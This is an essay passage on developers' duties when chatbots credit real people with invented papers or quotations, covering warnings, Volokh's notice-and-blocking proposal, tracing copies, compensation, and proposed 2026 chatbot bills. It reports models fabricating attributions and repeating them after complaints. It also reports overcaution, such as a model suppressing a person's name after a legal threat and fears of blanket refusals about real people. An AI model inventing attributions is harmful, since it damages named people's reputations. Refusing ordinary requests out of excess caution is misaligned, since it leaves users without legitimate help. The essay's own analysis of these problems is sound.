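Developers have a duty to take reasonable precautions against false attribution, even though they can't reduce errors to zero. Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, argue that hallucinations are inevitable and sometimes even desirable, and that defamation law should leave "breathing space" for them. They are right that a single false answer doesn't prove carelessness, but the inevitability of some errors doesn't excuse those that a simple lookup would have caught. Invention can be useful when a novelist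 wants a plot, but a model can invent one without attributing it to another living novelist.

Developers have good reason to keep reminding users to check a model's references even as the model improves. In *Probabilistic Obliteration and Formulaic Fabrication* (2026), the librarian Joel Blechinger cites the linguist Emily Bender, who warns that people will trust chatbots more, and so check them less, as their errors become rarer. That is a poor reason to leave a model inaccurate, because a better model can still let fewer errors through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 10 references in 100 wrong and users catch 80% of the errors, so that two get through. If a better model gets only two wrong and users catch half of them, one gets through. If users stopped checking altogether, two would get through, the same number as before, although readers might believe each one more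 readily.

### Warnings

Developers know much more than their users about how often their models invent things. A user who doesn't know about the risk has no reason to check an answer, and a warning takes almost no effort to give. Developers therefore owe their users a warning, which also protects the people named if it makes users check. Lidsky and Daves would require developers to warn users that hallucinations occur and how common they are.

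Few people think this asks too much of developers. The dispute is over whether a warning is enough, as OpenAI partly argued in *Walters*. But the person named never saw the warning. *Large Libel Models*, from The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that users who accept a disclaimer may give up their own right to sue, but not someone else's. A newspaper that accuses a man of a crime can't escape liability by adding that the story might be wrong. A label that clearly marks the text as fiction may work, but developers advertise their chatbots as sources of information.

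A specific warning helps more than a general one. If a developer's software searches for a cited article and finds no record of it, the developer should say so beside the reference.

### Acting on notice

Once someone has shown a company that a statement is false, the company can prevent at least some repetitions of it. Anyone who knows they are spreading a falsehood, and can stop with reasonable effort, should stop. In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh bases his proposal for "notice and blocking" on this reasoning.

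Volokh's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, gives an example of how a developer should respond to a report of false attribution. A man identified only as R.R. tells the company that its program has attributed quotations about him to publications that never printed them. An employee can confirm this with a couple of searches. The company adds the false claim to a table, and a filter checks the model's answers against the table before users see them. The filter will block some harmless answers and miss some false ones, but Volokh asks only for reasonable steps. He thinks a developer that says even these are impossible should have to prove it.

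Volokh compares the developer to a bookshop, which can be liable for a libellous book once it learns what the book contains, and to a reporter whose subject tells her that a story is wrong. In a 1989 case, the Supreme Court found that a newspaper could be liable partly because none of its staff had listened to tapes that might have cleared the man it accused.

The most serious objection is that people will use complaints to suppress the truth. A politician could call an accurate report of his conviction a hallucination, or a scholar could disown a real paper that a journal has since retracted. Volokh partly answers this by limiting the duty. He doesn't think the developer should have to investigate who is right when a person disputes an accusation made by a credible source. If the source doesn't exist, the developer has no competing accounts to compare. An employee of the developer could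 also find the retracted paper in the journal and reject the scholar's complaint.

Cost matters too. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

$$\text{cost} < \text{chance of harm} \times \text{size of harm} \times \text{share prevented}$$

Suppose a developer spends $200 to check one researcher's publications and block false credits to her for a year, and the block prevents 80% of the harm. The numbers in this example are invented.

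| Situation | Chance of harm in a year | Size of harm | Harm prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has complained | 0.1% | $500 | $0.40 | $200 |
| She has shown that the model credits her falsely | 60% | $500 | $240 | $200 |
| The same, but the false credit is harmless or flattering | 60% | $50 | $24 | $200 |

Before anyone complains, the developer would be spending $200 to prevent 40 cents of expected harm. A complaint makes the same work worth doing, because a falsehood that has already appeared is much more likely to appear again. If an automatic check worked equally well and cost 10 cents per researcher, it would be worth running for everyone without waiting for complaints.

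The last row supports the objection that false credit does little harm. At $200 a case, the developer could reasonably do nothing about a flattering error. But Volokh expects a developer to build the filter once and then just add entries. If that lowers the cost to $20 a case, even the flattering error is worth blocking.

The $50 also leaves out harm to other people. Blechinger uses the sociologist Robert Merton's distinction between two functions of a reference, leading readers to a work and giving its author recognition. An invented reference leads readers to no work, and the recognition it gives is nearly empty, because it belongs to no actual idea and may show only that the name is common in the model's training texts. Blechinger is concerned with citational justice, a movement that encourages scholars to cite more work by people their fields have overlooked. Zhao and colleagues found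 that invented references tend to credit researchers who have already published a lot, which works against that aim.

The scholars who lose out in this way will never know to complain, because the false reference doesn't mention them. Developers can therefore help them only through careful design, not by responding to notices.

### Tracing and correcting copies

Blocking a claim does not affect answers that people have already saved or published. The developer may have records of who received the false answer, but the person named has no way to find those people. Someone who has contributed to a harm and holds the information needed to limit it should help. A developer could therefore search its recent records after a valid complaint, tell the users who received the false answer, and give the complainant a written statement to show to journals and employers. Lidsky and Daves propose a narrower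 duty to keep search records for a limited time, so that plaintiffs can prove harm to their reputation.

A developer might reply that the copies are the fault of users who published text without checking it. In *The First Stab Theory*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh discusses a version of this argument and thinks it may be the best one for immunity. On this view, an AI answer is a first step in research, like a tip to the police, who are expected to investigate before they act. The law protects people who make mistaken reports in good faith because society wants the police to have the information.

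Many users stop at the first answer. Volokh imagines a doctor whom a search tool falsely links to malpractice. Patients won't investigate, because they can choose another doctor, and together their choices could ruin her practice. An author who publishes a reference has a much clearer duty to check it than a patient has to check a search result, and is usually more to blame than the developer when a false reference is published. That is a good reason to make the author correct the paper, but the developer should still tell the author that the reference is false.

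Privacy is the harder problem, because searching millions of conversations for a person's name would expose what other people had asked, and storing conversations for longer increases the risk of leaks. The developer could reduce this exposure by running the search automatically and contacting users itself, so that the complainant learns only how many people saw the claim. It should not have to keep conversations that users have deleted. The duty to trace copies is therefore weaker than the duty to block them, and tracing will often achieve little for someone who discovers the error years later.

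### Compensation

If a developer breaks one of its other duties and the person named suffers a loss as a result, the developer should compensate them. This is less demanding than making it pay for every error. Somebody has to bear the loss, and the developer earns money from its answers and can spread the cost of errors over all its customers, whereas the person named gains nothing from those answers. Having to pay also gives the developer a reason to take care.

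The main objection to holding developers liable is that they would make their models refuse to discuss real people. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh takes this seriously because juries may misjudge what was technically possible, and a lawsuit is expensive even for a defendant who wins. A rich company can absorb the expense, but a new competitor might not be able to buy insurance. A chatbot also can't reliably tell public figures from private ones, so its developer might make it cautious about both. Some evidence supports the objection, since ChatGPT stopped producing Brian Hood's name after he threatened to sue.

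A narrow duty would reduce this danger. If a developer is liable only for invented quotations that it failed to check, or for claims that it kept generating after a valid complaint, it can avoid liability without withholding anything true. Blocking a person's name entirely would be the wrong response, and a law could refuse to count it as a reasonable precaution.

Too little liability may be a more realistic worry than too much. John Goldberg, reviewing Volokh's article for Jotwell, thinks a person who can prove that an employer rejected her because of a chatbot's false claim has a strong case. But someone who learns from a friend that a chatbot makes false claims about him, and doesn't know who else has seen them, would struggle to prove that they caused any loss. Goldberg also thinks Congress might step in to protect the industry after a few successful suits, as it did for internet services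 with Section 230. Two years later, the law firm Benesch (2026) reported that early suits were struggling, often because plaintiffs hadn't proven harm.

Someone falsely credited with a decent paper usually needs a correction more than money, since she may have lost only a few hours. Payment makes more sense if the developer ignored her complaint and she had to spend weeks writing to journals about new copies of the error.

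### What developers say they accept

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of an execution error, in which the model understands the task but makes a mistake. Its listed remedies include avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. This is clear progress since the GPT-4 report that Volokh criticised, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet the standard.

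Anthropic publishes a similar document, called a constitution, for its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid conveying more confidence than it has. Claude should refuse to help users make defamatory claims about real people, and should consider harm to people outside the conversation. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do, which seems to include inventing a reference when the user asked for a real one.

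Anthropic gives nearly as much attention to the harm of excessive caution, and doesn't regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. That is reasonable, because a model that refused to name any scholar would be of little use to researchers. But this position doesn't specify how certain Claude should be before it credits someone with a paper.

Both companies therefore accept something close to a duty of care in design and a duty to tell users about uncertainty. But these are standards for the model's behaviour, and a person named in a false answer can't enforce them. The companies handle complaints separately, through the privacy procedures described earlier, where they promise less than notice and blocking would provide. Any commitment to trace copies or compensate people would have to come from the company, because changing the model's behaviour couldn't provide it.

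### Proposed laws

Most of the chatbot bills that US legislators proposed in 2026 protect users, especially children. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), most would have attorneys general enforce the rules, and fewer would let individuals sue. A few would make companies liable for certain harms to minors and prevent them from disclaiming that liability.

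| Proposal | What it would do | Would it help someone falsely credited with a paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois chatbot bill | Stop companies from disclaiming liability when false information leads to bodily harm, including to third parties | No, because she has no physical injury |
| New York chatbot bills | Create liability for misleading or harmful information given to a user | Probably not, because she is not the user |
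| Federal chatbot bill | Require regular notices that the user is talking to a chatbot | No |
| Virginia synthetic media bill | Extend defamation law to people depicted in synthetic media | Probably not, because a reference does not depict her |

The bill before the Illinois General Assembly at least recognises that a chatbot can harm someone who never used it. New York's Senate bill went to committee in January 2026, and PRIA's *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*, a page on a bill-tracking site, records no vote on it. The federal text, dated 9 July (U.S. Congress, 2026), would require a notice before the first answer and every hour after that. The notice would tell users what they are talking to, but not whether a reference is real.

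*2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*, by Ryan, Vance and Boley, explains that a defendant could reduce the damages under the Virginia bill by apologising before the lawsuit starts. A similar rule could suit false attributions if it also required the developer to stop its model from repeating the claim. An apology alone did little for James Keene, who says Google apologised to him and then repeated the error.

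The closest proposal to Volokh's comes from the James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank in Florida. It would let Section 230 protect developers unless a claimant showed, among other things, that they had suffered actual harm and that the developer had unreasonably failed to act after being notified. The condition about notice is sensible, but requiring actual harm would exclude most people credited with invented papers, however often they complained.

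### Dividing responsibility for one invented paper

Suppose a chatbot credits a real historian with an article that does not exist. An author cites it without looking for it, a journal prints the reference, and a citation database creates a stub entry for the article.

| Party | What it should have done | What it owes the historian after she complains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Looked up the article, or marked the reference as unverified | Block the false credit, test new models for it and confirm the error in writing |
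| Author | Opened the article before citing it | Ask the journal for a correction |
| Journal | Checked that the references exist | Correct the paper and send the new reference list to databases |
| Database | Labelled the entry as one with no known document | Remove the stub or mark it as disputed |

The author bears most of the blame for the printed reference, because he put his name to the paper and could have found the error in a minute. The journal comes next, since readers rely on it to check what it publishes. The database's stub may convince the next reader that the article is real, although the database did not invent or endorse it.

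The developer's share of the responsibility depends on how easily it could have caught the error and how often the model repeats it. One author's carelessness can explain a single false reference, but if the model gives the same reference to fifty authors, only the developer can stop it from reaching the next one. The authors' carelessness doesn't reduce the developer's responsibility.

After the historian complains, each party should correct its own copy without waiting for the others. The journal and the database should not require her to prove which model produced the reference before they act, since each can check that the article is missing.

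People who accept much of this can still reasonably disagree about whether a developer is more like a bookshop or an author. Lidsky has compared developers to bookshops or libraries, according to the Dallas Bar Association (2026). She and Daves would give a developer that status once it warns users and keeps records. Volokh thinks a developer should be at least as liable as a bookshop, and sometimes more, because it made the program that writes the text. As with Section 230, the case for treating the developer as the author is stronger for invented references than for someone else's mistakes that a model repeats accurately.

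They can also disagree about how many true answers are worth losing to prevent a false one. To calculate that number, they would first have to decide how much the historian's control over her own name matters compared with the convenience of a student looking for sources.

Blechinger's objection is more fundamental because he sees citation as a relationship between people, in which one scholar engages with another's ideas. He thinks generative AI is incompatible with this even when its references are correct, so in his view none of the five duties would be enough. But an author who uses a chatbot to find a real paper, then reads and responds to it, has engaged with the person who wrote it. Blechinger's criticism is much stronger against authors who never read the paper, which developers cannot do for them.
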